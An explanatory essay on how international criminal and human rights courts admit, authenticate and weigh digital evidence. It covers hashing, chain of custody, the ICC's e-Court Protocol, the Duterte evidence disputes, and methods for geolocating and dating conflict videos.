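# How international courts test digital evidence, and what this implies for AI incident records and model audits

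## What rules do international courts apply to evidence?

Digital evidence is information in digital form that a party offers to a court to prove a fact. In international cases it includes phone videos, social media posts, satellite images and call data records, which are a phone company's automatic records of which numbers were in contact, when, and through which cell sites. Much of it is open-source information, which any member of the public can obtain by observation, request or purchase. Much of it is also user-generated, meaning that ordinary people or the fighters themselves took the pictures and wrote the posts. White (2023), in *Closing cases with open-source*, reports that there were more hours of video from the Syrian conflict than the conflict had lasted.

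There is no international rule on how judges should test a digital file. According to the Asser Institute's *Assessment of digital evidence*, a short guide to trials of international crimes, the international criminal courts have only general rules of evidence, which cover a YouTube video and a typed order alike and differ little in substance from court to court. A party might one day offer as evidence an AI incident record (the logs and reports made when an AI system causes or nearly causes harm) or a model audit (a structured test of how an AI model behaves, or of its developer's safeguards). Judges would presumably apply the same rules to these, since the rules do not distinguish between kinds of file.

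### The courts and who comes before them

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries individuals. The *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court* (2021), the consolidated text of its 1998 founding treaty, gives it jurisdiction over four crimes: genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. A conviction can bring up to 30 years in prison, or life in the gravest cases.

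The International Court of Justice (ICJ) is the United Nations' court for disputes, and it hears them only between states, which argue first in writing and then at oral hearings. Cohen (2023) notes in *Documentary Evidence* that it has the most extensive rules on documents of any court that settles disputes between states.

Individuals and states can complain to the European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR) in Strasbourg that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Like the ICJ, the ECtHR cannot convict anyone.

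Before the ICC existed, the UN Security Council set up ad hoc tribunals in 1993 and 1994 to try individuals for crimes in the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, respectively. A successor body, the International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals (IRMCT), handles their remaining work. The ICC largely adopted the tribunals' evidentiary practices.

### The words judges use

Admissibility is whether a court may consider an item at all. Weight, or probative value, is how far an admitted item persuades the judges. *Evidence in International Criminal Trials* (Hohler, 2026), a lecture by a serving ICC judge, explains that an admissible item may carry almost no weight, while an inadmissible one is excluded however persuasive it would have been.

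Three further terms describe the item itself. Authenticity means that it is what the party offering it says it is. Integrity means that nobody has changed it since a stated moment, usually when it was collected. Reliability means that the judges can trust what it says or shows. Suppose a militia commander posts on his own Facebook page that his men have captured a town. The company confirms that the account is his, and the copy in court matches the post that investigators saved. The post is authentic and its integrity is sound. If he was boasting and his men never reached the town, it is unreliable as proof of the attack. It may still be decent evidence that he wanted people to think he was in command.

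Corroboration is support from independent evidence. For example, a satellite image that shows a town burning can corroborate a post from the same day about the fire, but copies of that post cannot, because they are not independent.

Lawyers do not all use these words the same way. White, for example, calls an item "reliable" if it is what it purports to be and "authentic" if nobody has tampered with it, so her reliability is close to authenticity as defined above and her authenticity is close to integrity. The Asser Institute's categories are closer to the definitions here. Its authenticity category includes tracing a file's origin, reviewing its metadata (data about the file, such as its time, device and location) and checking its hash value, a short string computed from the file that changes if any bit of the file changes. Its reliability category includes the source's reputation and possible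 bias, and how the collector worked.

### What the ICC's rules ask for

Article 69(4) of the ICC Statute, the central provision, allows judges to rule on the relevance or admissibility of any item. Among other things, they consider its probative value and whether using it would make the trial, or the assessment of a witness's testimony, less fair. White describes this as a three-part test, now general across the international criminal courts, in which judges consider whether the item bears on a fact in dispute and how much it could prove, then weigh that against the harm it might do to the fairness of the proceedings. In a 2021 decision in Al Hassan, which Hohler cites, an ICC trial chamber held that when the other side contests admissibility on these grounds, the party offering the item has the burden of showing that it is admissible.

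Under Article 69(4) of the Rome Statute, the ICC "may" rule on the relevance or admissibility of evidence, and that word has led to a good deal of argument. The court's *Rules of Procedure and Evidence* supply most of the detail. Rule 63(2) gives a chamber authority "to assess freely all evidence submitted" when determining its relevance or admissibility. Free assessment, a civil-law idea, means that judges decide for themselves how much weight to give each item. The law does not rank a signed document above a video or a witness above a phone record. National rules of evidence do not bind the judges.

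Rule 63(4) forbids a chamber to impose a legal requirement of corroboration for any crime, in particular crimes of sexual violence. A single video could therefore prove a fact, but it would still have to convince the judges beyond reasonable doubt. The ad hoc tribunals were stricter about a certain type of written witness statement. According to the IRMCT's case-law database, the judges in Milan Martić's 2008 appeal held that such a statement could be the sole basis for a conviction only if the accused had had the chance to cross-examine the witness. An anonymous video raises a similar worry because nobody can question the person who filmed it, but Rules 63 and 64 contain no equivalent restriction.

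Under Rule 64(1), a party that objects to an item's relevance or admissibility must do so when the other side submits it. If the problem was not known then, the party may object as soon as it comes to light. Judges must give reasons for any ruling they make and may not consider evidence they have ruled out. A separate exclusion in Article 69(7) covers evidence obtained by violating the Statute or internationally recognised human rights, and the chamber must rule on that exclusion if a party applies.

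Rule 63 is deliberately loose. The Case Matrix Network, which publishes a commentary on the Court's law, describes it as a compromise. A French draft of February 1999 would have made all evidence admissible in principle, while a later proposal would have required the judges to assess every item for admissibility. The states settled on a text that allows the judges to make this assessment without requiring it.

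### Why the rules are so loose

International courts have fewer technical rules of admissibility than common-law courts, partly because they have no juries. In common-law countries, these rules developed largely to keep misleading material away from jurors. In international courts, professional judges hear the evidence, and the drafters of their rules assumed that judges could look at a doubtful document and then discount it.

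The ad hoc tribunals' rules are brief partly because their drafters had little precedent beyond Nuremberg, whose judges had also worked without technical rules, and because they had to combine common-law and civil-law traditions. White sees this brevity as a choice meant to leave judges free to deal with new problems.

The nature of the crimes is another reason for flexible rules, since a court that insisted on perfect exhibits would have very little evidence to consider. Gillett (2023), in *Fact-Finding Without Rules*, points out that the ICC works in places as different as Afghanistan, the Central African Republic and Ukraine, each with its own law on gathering evidence, and that people expect its investigations to begin while the fighting goes on. Investigators in those conditions rarely get a complete chain of custody, the record of everyone who held an item and everything done to it,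 and sometimes they cannot enter the country. For example, White notes that the UN mechanism set up to collect evidence on Syria had no access to Syrian territory at the time she wrote, and depended on digital material and other people's cooperation.

Gillett also warns that, because the ICC's Statute and Rules contain nothing specific to online material, judges can make mistakes about it and can treat the same kind of file differently in different cases, or even within one case. He argues that judges have already been inconsistent, both in their views on the authenticity of particular material and in the standards they apply. He proposes a framework, drawn from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, that would bring outside specialists into the judges' deliberations, but it has no legal force. His criticism is harder to dismiss, because the flexibility that lets one chamber accept an imperfect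 video also lets the next reject a similar one without having to explain the difference.

### The growth in volume

The volume of evidence puts these rules under strain. The ICC's 2021 trial judgment in *The Prosecutor v. Dominic Ongwen*, on a commander of the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, runs to 1,077 pages, and the judges recognised 5,149 items of documentary evidence as formally submitted. In July 2025 another chamber convicted Alfred Yekatom and Patrice-Edouard Ngaïssona, two leaders of the Anti-Balaka militia in the Central African Republic, in a trial where it recognised 19,590 such items. Hohler reports both counts.

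| | Ongwen (2021) | Yekatom and Ngaïssona (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Documentary items formally submitted | 5,149 | 19,590 |
| Witnesses | 186 | 174 |
| Accused | 1 | 2 |

The number of documents nearly quadrupled while the number of witnesses fell slightly. Two trials are too few to show a trend, and the second had two accused. "Documentary" evidence also includes paper, photographs, videos, satellite images and phone records, so the figures do not show how many items were digital. According to Opinio Juris' *Digital Evidence Before the ICC* (2025), the later total included about 943 items related to Facebook evidence, close to one in twenty.

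### Ruling on each item, or waiting for the judgment

With nearly 20,000 items, it matters a great deal when judges rule on admissibility. Early ICC chambers followed the admission approach, in which judges decided whether to admit each item when a party offered it and left only its weight for the end. Since 2016, chambers have increasingly used the submission approach. The judges recognise an item as formally submitted, note any objections, and consider its relevance, admissibility and weight when they deliberate on the judgment. Exclusion under Article 69(7) remains an exception to this approach.

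A ruling by the ICC (2024) in the Yekatom and Ngaïssona trial gives a fair idea of the usual procedure. Yekatom's lawyers had asked to submit audio, video and photographic material. The judges noted the arguments about its relevance and probative value, and deferred their own assessment until they deliberated on the judgment.

The case for waiting is strongest on authenticity. The argument reached the Appeals Chamber in the ICC's *The Prosecutor v. Laurent Gbagbo and Charles Blé Goudé* (2017). Gbagbo was a former president of Côte d'Ivoire and Blé Goudé his political ally. The prosecutor had offered 161 items, some of which purported to come from the Ivorian gendarmerie. The trial judges remarked that some items lacked a date, signature or name, but they accepted all 161 as submitted and said that further evidence might be necessary.

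Gbagbo's lawyers replied that authenticity depends on the document itself, so the judges had no reason to delay ruling on it. They said that by refusing to rule, the chamber had in effect presumed the documents genuine and left the defence to prove otherwise. Blé Goudé's team added that doubtful documents would clutter the record, and that lawyers might show witnesses material the judges would later exclude.

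The Appeals Chamber unanimously rejected all of these arguments. It reasoned that other evidence may help show whether a document is authentic, including evidence submitted later in the trial for another purpose. An item does not become inadmissible because a party supplied too little information when submitting it, but the judges said that a trial chamber should then be more willing to accept late objections under Rule 64(1). They called the fear of tainted witnesses speculative. They treated the complaint about clutter as largely outside the appeal, which concerned these particular documents and not the general policy of deferral. The ruling is therefore narrower than people sometimes assume.

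The trial judges' method gained broader support in March 2018, when the ICC Appeals Chamber endorsed it in a case against Jean-Pierre Bemba and four others for offences against the administration of justice. Amnesty International's commentary *ICC Bemba et al judgment admitting mistakes on admitting evidence* argues that this endorsement stretched the Statute too far. Its companion piece, *Appeal judgment raises serious questions regarding the fairness of the ICC's approach*, identifies the most contentious part of the ruling, which is that a trial chamber need not rule on admissibility even when a party has objected.

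Two ICC judges have argued the opposing case. Geoffrey Henderson, who dissented in the Gbagbo trial, complained that without any filter the record had been "flooded with documents of doubtful authenticity" and with anonymous hearsay. Chile Eboe-Osuji argued that Rule 64, which obliges parties to object when an item comes in, implies that the judges have a duty to answer the objection. Amnesty International's *Time to Clarify ICC Rules on Admission of Evidence* reports his reasoning with approval, along with his concern that an accused person will struggle to appeal a judgment without knowing how the judges treated the evidence. White's account supports this concern. Chambers have said that they will consider every item but may not discuss each one in the judgment, so a defendant may never learn how the judges treated a given video.

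Heinze (2025), in *The Trial Judgment in Yekatom and Ngaïssona*, takes a middle position. He thinks the objections have merit, but he finds the admission approach no more convincing when authenticity is in doubt, because judges often cannot settle the doubt until they have more evidence. He suggests there was possibly no alternative to the submission approach in a case with this many exhibits. Ngaïssona's lawyers had complained of an overflowing record. The chamber answered that the submission approach was firmly established and that the lawyers had had every opportunity to argue about individual items. The judges delivered their verdict a little over seven months after closing statements, within the Court's ten-month target. Heinze credits good case management generally, so the speed is weak evidence for the submission approach.

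The majority seems to have the better reading of the text, because "may" in Article 69(4) and the bargain behind Rule 63 are hard to read as a duty to rule. The fairness objection still stands, and it is strongest for digital files. A defence team facing thousands of posts cannot tell which ones the judges regard as serious, so it must either contest all of them or guess. The party offering the files has a milder version of the same problem, because it may learn only from the judgment that its proof of authenticity fell short. White notes that judges have occasionally ruled on digital material before the judgment, which suggests that some of them see the problem.

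### How much proof is enough

The ICC applies three standards of proof, which become stricter as a case moves forward. To issue an arrest warrant, judges need reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed a crime within the Court's jurisdiction. That conclusion must be reasonable but need not be the only reasonable one. Videos on Facebook and YouTube helped meet this standard in the warrant against the Libyan commander Mahmoud Al-Werfalli.

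To send a case to trial, a pre-trial chamber needs substantial grounds to believe that the person committed the crimes charged. The Court usually defines this as "concrete and tangible proof demonstrating a clear line of reasoning". The judges repeated that test in April 2026 in the case of Rodrigo Duterte, former president of the Philippines. They added that they could not conclusively decide at that stage how far to trust the evidence, since they normally receive witness accounts only in writing.

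Article 66(3) requires proof beyond reasonable doubt for a conviction. A doubt counts as reasonable only if it is logical, fits common sense and can be traced to the evidence, including what is missing from it or inconsistent in it. Any inference the judges draw from circumstantial evidence must be the only reasonable one. The standard applies to guilt, and the judges weigh the evidence as a whole, so no video has to meet it alone.

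The ICJ judges states, and its Statute sets no standard of proof. The Court has set its own according to the gravity of the claim. In 2007, in Bosnia and Herzegovina's genocide case against Serbia, it required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity. For the claim that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide, it required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation. In 2015, in Croatia's case against Serbia, it held that judges may infer genocidal intent from a pattern of conduct only if no other inference is reasonable, which is close to the ICC's rule on circumstantial evidence.

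The ECtHR has also used the phrase "beyond reasonable doubt" since its 1978 judgment in Ireland v. the United Kingdom, but not as a criminal court would. Proof can come from several strong, clear and concordant inferences, or from presumptions of fact that the state has not rebutted. The Court does not tell national judges what evidence to admit. It said in Balazs v. Hungary, which the Asser Institute quotes, that the right to a fair hearing sets no rules on how evidence should be admitted or assessed.

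The European Court of Human Rights can also shift the burden of proof to the state when the facts lie wholly or largely within the authorities' knowledge, as with an injury in custody. The state then has to give a convincing explanation. A phone video of a healthy man entering a police station, together with a hospital record of his injuries from the next morning, could be enough to require that explanation. At the ICC, the prosecutor would still bear the whole burden, because Article 67 of the Rome Statute protects the accused from any reversal of it.

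## How is online material collected and preserved for court?

Judges who assess evidence freely have no checklist for an online video, but they still need to know where it came from and whether anyone has changed it. Whether they can find out depends largely on what someone did when first saving it, often years before the trial and without a lawyer's advice.

In an invented example, an analyst at a small human rights group is searching public Telegram channels and finds a 48-second video of men in uniform setting fire to a clinic. The channel's owner posted it three days earlier with a caption naming the town. The analyst does not know who filmed it, and the owner could delete the post at any moment.

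### Capturing the post

The best-known guide to this work is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley. The UN edition followed in 2022. The protocol divides an investigation into online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and analysis. Investigators repeat the cycle whenever a finding suggests a new search.

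The analyst should start her record before she saves anything. Under the protocol, she writes down the question she was trying to answer, what she already knew, what she was assuming and which search terms she used. She may have to explain these choices in court, where a lawyer could suggest that she looked only for material against one side. It therefore also helps to consider in advance what exonerating material would look like.

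Then she captures the post. The protocol's list of items to collect includes the web address, the page's source code, an image of the full page, the video file with any embedded metadata, and context such as the account name and comments. A screenshot alone would be a poor record because it does not contain the video and anyone can edit an image. She also records her name, the time and details of the machine she used.

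Many small groups collect online material with free tools, and the other side may challenge the tool at trial. The Berkeley Protocol therefore advises finding out who made a tool, whether anyone independent has audited it, and whether its makers are likely to keep maintaining it.

### What a hash value proves

The analyst next runs the video file through a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any size into a string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. A small change to the input gives a completely different result. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. If someone changes a single bit of the video, the chance that the new file has the same hash is about 1 in 2^256, a 78-digit number.

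If an expert computes the hash of the file in evidence four years later and gets the string that the analyst wrote down, the expert can conclude that the two files are identical, bit for bit. This establishes the file's integrity only from the moment of capture. The match does not show who filmed the clinic, when they filmed it, or whether the men in uniform were actors. It also does not show whether the channel's owner cut the video before posting it or replaced it in the three days before the capture.

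A hash is also only as trustworthy as the record of it. Someone who controls both the video and the log could replace the video and write a new hash beside it. The analyst can guard against this by sending the hash to an outsider on the day of capture. In July 2026 Quick, in *Toward Cybersecurity Standards for Digital Evidence at the ICC*, recommended logs whose entries form a chain. In such a log, software computes a hash for each entry from the entry's text and the hash of the entry before it:

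hash of entry *n* = H(text of entry *n* + hash of entry *n* − 1)

Here H is the hash function. Altering an entry changes its hash and the hash of every later entry. The log's owner could still recompute the whole chain, so an outsider should hold a copy of the latest hash here too.

### What the platform removes

Phones usually store a photo's metadata in a block called EXIF, which can include the device type, GPS coordinates and time. Quick notes that X, Facebook and Telegram routinely strip this data from uploaded files. Platforms also recompress files. The analyst's copy of the clinic video therefore probably contains no location, and its picture differs slightly from what the camera recorded.

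If investigators later find the man who filmed the fire and he still has the original on his phone, its hash will therefore not match the analyst's, even though the footage is the same. The mismatch would not indicate tampering. An expert would have to compare the pictures themselves, and the phone's version would probably make the better exhibit because its metadata survive.

Metadata that survive can still be wrong. Quick warns that a phone's clock may be inaccurate and that anyone who handles the file can change its metadata. The Engine Room's *Resources for Human Rights Documenters*, a guide for activists, says a time stamp can verify when a photo or video was taken, but Quick's caution is safer for court. A time stamp is a good reason to look at a particular day, and analysts can then test it against shadows, weather and landmarks in the footage.

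### Storage, working copies and custody

The analyst stores the captured file where nobody can overwrite it, and her colleagues work on copies. An exact copy has the same hash as the original. Brightening a dark frame or blurring a child's face creates a new file with a new hash, and the log should record the edit and which file it was made from. There may be several versions of a video by the time it reaches court.

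| Version of the clinic video | Who holds it | Same hash as the captured file? |
|---|---|---|
| Original on the phone | The person who filmed it | No, if Telegram recompressed the upload |
| Captured file | The human rights group, then the prosecutor | This is the reference |
| Exact working copy | The group's analysts | Yes |
| Brightened or blurred copy | The group's analysts | No |
| Copy converted for the courtroom | The court's registry | No |

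A chain of custody shows who could have changed a file and when. The Berkeley Protocol recommends a system that tracks how people collect and handle each item and keeps possible evidence separate from everything else. Organisations should decide who has access to which data. They should also log what they delete, who deleted it, when and why, because an unexplained gap can cause serious problems if the rest of the collection goes to court.

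The judges in the Yekatom and Ngaïssona case were fairly relaxed about custody. According to Opinio Juris, they saw no reason to doubt that the Facebook material and the call data records matched what the authorities had obtained from the companies. They accepted the chains of custody for the call data records "as reflected in the metadata", and dismissed unsupported allegations of tampering with the Facebook material as speculative. The analyst didn't get the clinic video from a company, so her own log has to provide more of the proof of custody.

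### From the group's server to the courtroom

The group sends the video to the ICC prosecutor, who decides to use it. The ICC's *Unified Technical protocol (“E-court Protocol”)* then sets the file formats and metadata that parties must supply. In the version the Court filed in May 2023, every item gets a unique number, and the party fills in a row of fields for it. Four of these fields matter most for testing the clinic video.

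| Field | What the party enters | For the clinic video |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Custody | Everyone who held the item, in date order | The analyst, her group, then the prosecutor's office |
| Digital Signature | A hash value, computed with the MD5 formula | The hash of the captured file |
| Source Identity | Whoever provided the item, by name or, if protected, by reference number | The analyst or her group, not the person who filmed the fire |
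| Main Date | For electronic files, the date of last modification | Quite possibly the evening of capture, not the day of the fire |

The last row shows how a correctly completed form can mislead. A reader who takes "Main Date" for the date of the events would be wrong by at least three days.

MD5 is an old formula, and it is now easy to build two different files that share an MD5 hash. Quick cites Flame, malware discovered in 2012, whose makers exploited this to forge a digital signature. Someone who had prepared two versions of a video in advance could post one, wait for investigators to record its hash, then produce the other and accuse them of swapping the files. The analyst can avoid this problem by recording a SHA-256 hash as well. Even with MD5 alone, a forger could not, in practice, alter the existing clinic video and keep its hash.

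A party may supply the original electronic file, but to rely on a video in the courtroom, it must convert the video to a standard format, such as an MP4 at two megabits per second. The judges may therefore watch a copy whose hash differs from the one on the form. The party that collected the original must preserve it, and an expert should examine it if the parties dispute a blurred detail.

The prosecutor must also disclose the video, which means giving it to the defence before trial. The *Videos* chapter of the Leiden Guidelines, a digest of tribunal rulings, cites the Katanga and Ngudjolo Chui case, in which ICC judges treated a video as disclosed only once the defence could fully understand its content. That requires a date, a time, a place and a translation into one of the Court's working languages. If the men at the clinic are shouting, someone has to transcribe and translate their words.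 Poor sound can also lead judges to reject a video. In the Mladić trial at the Yugoslavia tribunal, judges first allowed the defence to use a barely audible recording with subtitles and told it to find a better version, but eventually rejected the video for lack of probative value.

Parties should normally submit the whole video. A party that offers an excerpt should state whether the full footage is available and who cut the excerpt. The e-Court Protocol also requires the excerpt to keep the original time codes. In the trial of the Congolese commander Bosco Ntaganda, the defence offered only excerpts of a broadcast, but the judges admitted all of it because the full version gave the context.

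The date could be a bigger problem for the clinic video. The Ntaganda judges refused to admit another video because the prosecution knew when a station had broadcast it but not when it was filmed. A Telegram post raises the same problem, because its date shows only the latest the video could have been filmed. Under the submission approach, a chamber would probably consider this when weighing the video in its judgment.

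### Which of these documents bind anyone

Only the e-Court Protocol is binding, and it binds only the parties and participants in ICC cases that use it, not Telegram, the analyst or other courts. It also mainly covers format, so a party can complete every field for a forged video.

The Berkeley Protocol is advisory. Staff from the ICC prosecutor's office contributed to it, and it warns in its foreword that information gathered by unsound methods "cannot be regarded as reliable", but no ICC rule gives that warning legal effect. An investigator who ignores the protocol breaks no rule of evidence but may find it harder to persuade the judges.

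The Leiden Guidelines are advisory too, although the rulings they summarise were binding in their own cases. Their wording is sometimes firmer than the law. For example, one guideline requires a party to show that a video is authentic on its face before judges can admit it. That reflects what particular chambers did, but the Appeals Chamber's ruling in the Gbagbo case is more lenient.

In 2022, the ICC prosecutor's office and Eurojust, the EU agency that helps national prosecutors work together, also issued non-binding guidelines for civil society groups that document international crimes. The guidelines put the duty to do no harm first. Following them, the analyst might decide not to contact the person who filmed the fire, even though his name would greatly improve her record.

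### Collection at scale

The ICC prosecutor's office receives large amounts of material. In May 2023 it launched OTPLink, a portal that anyone can use to submit possible evidence from any device with a web connection. In its launch statement, the office described the portal as a single access point replacing several older systems. OTPLink is part of a wider programme, Project Harmony, which also includes an evidence store and a search system, according to the ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *Delivering Better* (2023). The programme uses AI to find patterns and to transcribe and translate recordings.

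By October 2024, OTPLink had received 74,803 submissions containing more than 400,000 files, according to figures Quick takes from the ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *OTP Annual Report 2024* (2024). That is around 4,400 submissions a month, with about five files in each. Elsewhere in the same essay, Quick refers to hundreds of thousands of submissions a year, which is correct only if one counts files rather than submissions.

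Private archives work on a similar scale. Mnemonic, a nonprofit that preserves online footage of conflicts, archived and verified more than 500,000 videos within eight weeks of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, according to Quick. At roughly 9,000 videos a day, "verified" can hardly mean that someone examined each one as closely as a contested exhibit. Saving a video quickly is still valuable, because the post may be gone the next day.

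An open portal also admits material from people with bad motives. Rodrigo Duterte's lawyers made this point in September 2026, while he awaited trial on charges arising from his campaign against illegal drugs. *Duterte camp asks ICC to tighten verification of digital evidence* (Millenas, 2026) reports their complaint that OTPLink does not check submitters' identities. They added that the prosecutor's office had itself recognised the danger of forged submissions.

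By then the prosecution had disclosed more than 25,000 items in the case. According to Rasing (2026), in *FPRRD camp asks ICC to amend e-court protocol, add expert verification*, the defence described many duplicates, illegible documents and recordings without transcripts. It expected another 200 gigabytes. These are one side's complaints, but they describe common problems with bulk collection, which hashing does not prevent.

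### Should better documentation earn more weight?

Quick mainly argues that the ICC has modernised how it collects evidence faster than how it authenticates it. On this view, OTPLink and the e-Court Protocol organise files but do not establish that a file is what it seems to be.

Quick writes that the e-Court Protocol's fields do not cover hashes or chains of custody, but the May 2023 version has a field for each. A narrower version of the criticism still holds. The custody field lists people and dates but not what each person did to the file, the hash standard is MD5, and no field covers the tools or method of capture. The party offering the evidence also fills in the form itself.

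Quick's legal argument starts from Article 69(4) of the Rome Statute. He reasons that a video with no metadata and no traceable history is not probative at all, because judges cannot tell what it shows, where or when. He adds that the accused's right to challenge evidence under Article 67 means little without a capture log and a hash. The first claim is too strong, because judges can often establish the place from buildings in the frame or learn the date from a witness who was there, even if Telegram has stripped the file's metadata. Quick himself would admit such a video and reduce its weight, which assumes that it has some probative value.

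Quick proposes a graduated standard. A party would supply a log of the source device, the date and time, the tools, the investigator's name and a SHA-256 hash. If field conditions made this impossible, the party would explain those conditions and describe how the file had passed from person to person. Files would be classed as originals, documented derivatives, known edits or copies compressed by a platform. Each file would be scored on how complete its documentation is, and a higher score would give it more weight. Quick also wants methods that a second investigator could repeat with the same result.

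The most serious objection to Quick's standard is that it disadvantages victims. Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh recorded their experiences on their own phones, with no forensic equipment and no reason to think about hashes. Quick replies that his standard affects the weight of evidence and never its admissibility, so a judge would still consider their recordings. This only partly answers the objection, because a well-funded organisation's better-documented video will tend to count for more than a refugee's, even when both are genuine.

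Small organisations have a similar problem, for which Quick proposes training and funding but does not estimate the cost. Computing a SHA-256 hash is free and takes seconds, though, and writing down a web address takes little longer. A court could reasonably expect both steps from any organisation that collects evidence as its regular work, but not from someone filming an attack on her own street.

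Witness safety is harder, because a complete custody record identifies people who could be threatened. Quick accepts that safety can rule out full documentation. Existing rules offer partial protection. The e-Court Protocol allows a reference number in place of a protected person's name, and the Berkeley Protocol advises investigators to keep confidential sources and methods apart from the information they must disclose. The Leiden Guidelines recommend consulting the people who appear in a video before disclosing it, if possible. None of these measures helps if the footage itself identifies the person who filmed the clinic, for example because he was the only one standing at a particular window.

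A score for documentation would also measure the wrong thing in some cases. A state security service could stage a video, hash it at once, keep a perfect log and score higher than the refugee. Documentation should therefore count only when it can settle the doubt in question. A missing log is a good reason for caution when the defence plausibly claims that someone edited the file after collection, but it is nearly irrelevant when the dispute is about whether the men in uniform were soldiers.

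In September 2026 the Duterte defence proposed a stricter standard than Quick's. It wanted every open-source or user-generated item to be covered by an expert report, and a new e-Court field to show whether each item would have one. Each report would cover the source, the chain of custody, the metadata, the hash at the time of capture and the steps the expert took to check for editing, and could deal with several items.

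The prosecution called this unreasonable. *ICC prosecution opposes Duterte defense bid to require expert reports for digital evidence* (Millenas, 2026) quotes its argument that reports from the UN, government websites and reputable newspapers need no expert. It conceded that anonymous posts on social media might need one, and the clinic video would fall into that group.

*ICC rejects Duterte bid on digital evidence* (Millenas, 2026) reports that Trial Chamber III sided with the prosecution on 28 September. The judges said that the requirement could cause "needless delay", given the volume of evidence. They also held that it reversed the order they had laid down, in which the defence first identifies a problem with a specific item and the prosecution then decides whether an expert report or other support is needed. They approved a prosecution request for a new field recording an item's web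 address at the time of capture.

The delay was a real concern. If a fifth of the 25,000 items were open-source or user-generated and each took an expert one day, the work would take one person about 20 years, although grouped reports would shorten that. The chamber's order of steps also makes it harder for the defence to challenge the evidence. To identify a specific problem with the clinic video, the defence needs to know how the analyst found it, what she saved and which software she used. A web address doesn't provide this information, and it no longer works if the owner has deleted the channel.

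## How is a video tied to a place, a time and a person?

A perfect capture log proves only that the video in court is the file the analyst saved from Telegram. The prosecutor still has to prove where the video was filmed, when it was filmed and who it shows. Proving one of these does little to prove the others, since the video might show real soldiers lighting a real fire in a different town or a different war.

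| Claim | What usually supports it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Men set fire to a clinic | The footage, damage to the building, witnesses | Someone staged or altered the scene |
| They did it in this town on this day | Landmarks, shadows, weather, satellite images | The caption is false, or the clip is old |
| This man took part or gave the order | Faces, voices, uniforms, people who know him | He only resembles the man, or was never on camera |

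Linking a video to a person is usually harder than linking it to a place or time. An analyst can check place and time remotely because buildings stay where they are and the sun's path is predictable. But people may cover their faces, anyone can buy a uniform, and the prosecutor often wants to convict a commander who was not near the camera.

### Finding the earliest copy

The analyst starts by looking for older versions of the video. She takes several still frames and runs a reverse image search, which finds similar pictures online. If a video captioned as a recent fire turns up in a post from five years ago, the caption is false and she can stop. An older copy may also be longer or sharper, or lead to the person who filmed it.

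Finding no earlier version of a video is weaker evidence, because search engines do not cover private chat groups and people delete posts, but some judges have still given it weight. *Old Doubts, New Doubts* (McDermott, Queener and Simon, 2024) describes a Dutch war crimes case in which a police investigator explained that the videos had appeared on YouTube on the day of the events or shortly afterwards, and that searches had found no earlier versions. The appeal judges saw no reason to think that anyone had manipulated or staged the footage. They reasoned that a quick upload leaves a forger little time, but this argument is weaker now that AI tools can produce a convincing clip in minutes.

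### Matching the landmarks

Geolocation means working out where someone took a picture by matching what is in it to a known place. The analyst lists the fixed features in the clinic video, such as a water tower, a bend in the road and the gap between two buildings. She then searches maps and satellite images of the town for a spot with the same arrangement. Many towns have a water tower, so one landmark is poor evidence. She should also look for mismatches, such as a large building that should be in the frame but isn't.

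Several landmarks are much more useful than one for locating a camera. The analyst must work out seven numbers: three for the camera's position, three for its direction and tilt, and one for its zoom. Each landmark whose true position she knows gives two measurements, how far across the frame it appears and how far up. Four landmarks give eight measurements, just enough to place the camera. Each additional landmark then tests the result, and a wrong location would probably fail.

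Judges do reject poor matches. The Leiden Guidelines' *B. Photographs* chapter describes a trial in which a defence expert relied on photographs of a crater. The judges found that these showed neither the crater nor the floor tiles in the original picture. They also objected that the expert had used software to straighten the photographs and remove the distortion caused by the camera angle. Analysts routinely straighten pictures to compare them with a satellite view, so it is safer to keep the unedited frame and show the court both versions.

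### Working out the time

Chronolocation means working out when someone took a picture. The date of the Telegram post gives the latest possible time, and shadows can narrow it down. Suppose the caption dates the fire to 10 October, the town lies at 35° north, and a 3-metre pole outside the clinic casts a 3.6-metre shadow. The height of the sun above the horizon, *h*, follows from the pole and its shadow:

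tan *h* = 3 / 3.6, so *h* ≈ 40°

That height depends on the latitude φ, on the sun's declination δ (its angle north or south of the equator, which changes with the date) and on the hour angle *H*, which grows by 15° for every hour before or after solar noon:

sin *h* = sin φ sin δ + cos φ cos δ cos *H*

On 10 October δ is about −6.5°, which makes *H* about 30°, or two hours from solar noon. The shadow is the same length at 10 in the morning and 2 in the afternoon, so the analyst uses its direction to tell which is right. In this town a shadow points north-west in the morning and north-east in the afternoon. She then converts solar time to local clock time. An error of a tenth in the shadow's length would put her answer off by roughly 20 minutes.

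This calculation takes the date from the caption. An analyst who distrusts the caption can also measure the shadow's exact direction and solve for the date, but the result is cruder. The sun takes almost the same path on 10 October and around 3 March, so she gets two possible dates and can't tell the year. An error of two degrees in the sun's declination moves the date by about five days in October. Around the winter solstice, when the sun's path hardly changes from day to day, the same error can move it by more than three weeks.

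Weather records and other people's posts can help check the date and time in a video's caption. If the caption says the afternoon of 10 October, but records show heavy rain then and the road in the video is dry, the caption is doubtful. Posts about smoke from several residents at around two o'clock would support the caption, provided the residents were not repeating one another.

### Checking the ground from above

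Satellite images are the main check on ground footage, partly because neither the person filming nor the men in uniform can control them. If an image from 8 October shows the clinic with its roof and one from 13 October shows a burnt shell, the fire happened between those dates. Footage of the fire posted on 10 October narrows the range to two days.

In the trial of Radislav Krstić, a Bosnian Serb general, over the Srebrenica massacre, the Yugoslavia tribunal relied partly on American aerial reconnaissance pictures. They showed freshly dug earth where survivors and investigators placed the mass graves. Later pictures showed new digging at those sites and new graves in more remote places. From the pictures and forensic links between the graves, the judges concluded that Bosnian Serb forces had moved the bodies in early autumn 1995 to hide the killings. The pictures could date each disturbance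 only to the interval between one flight and the next, and satellite images have the same limit.

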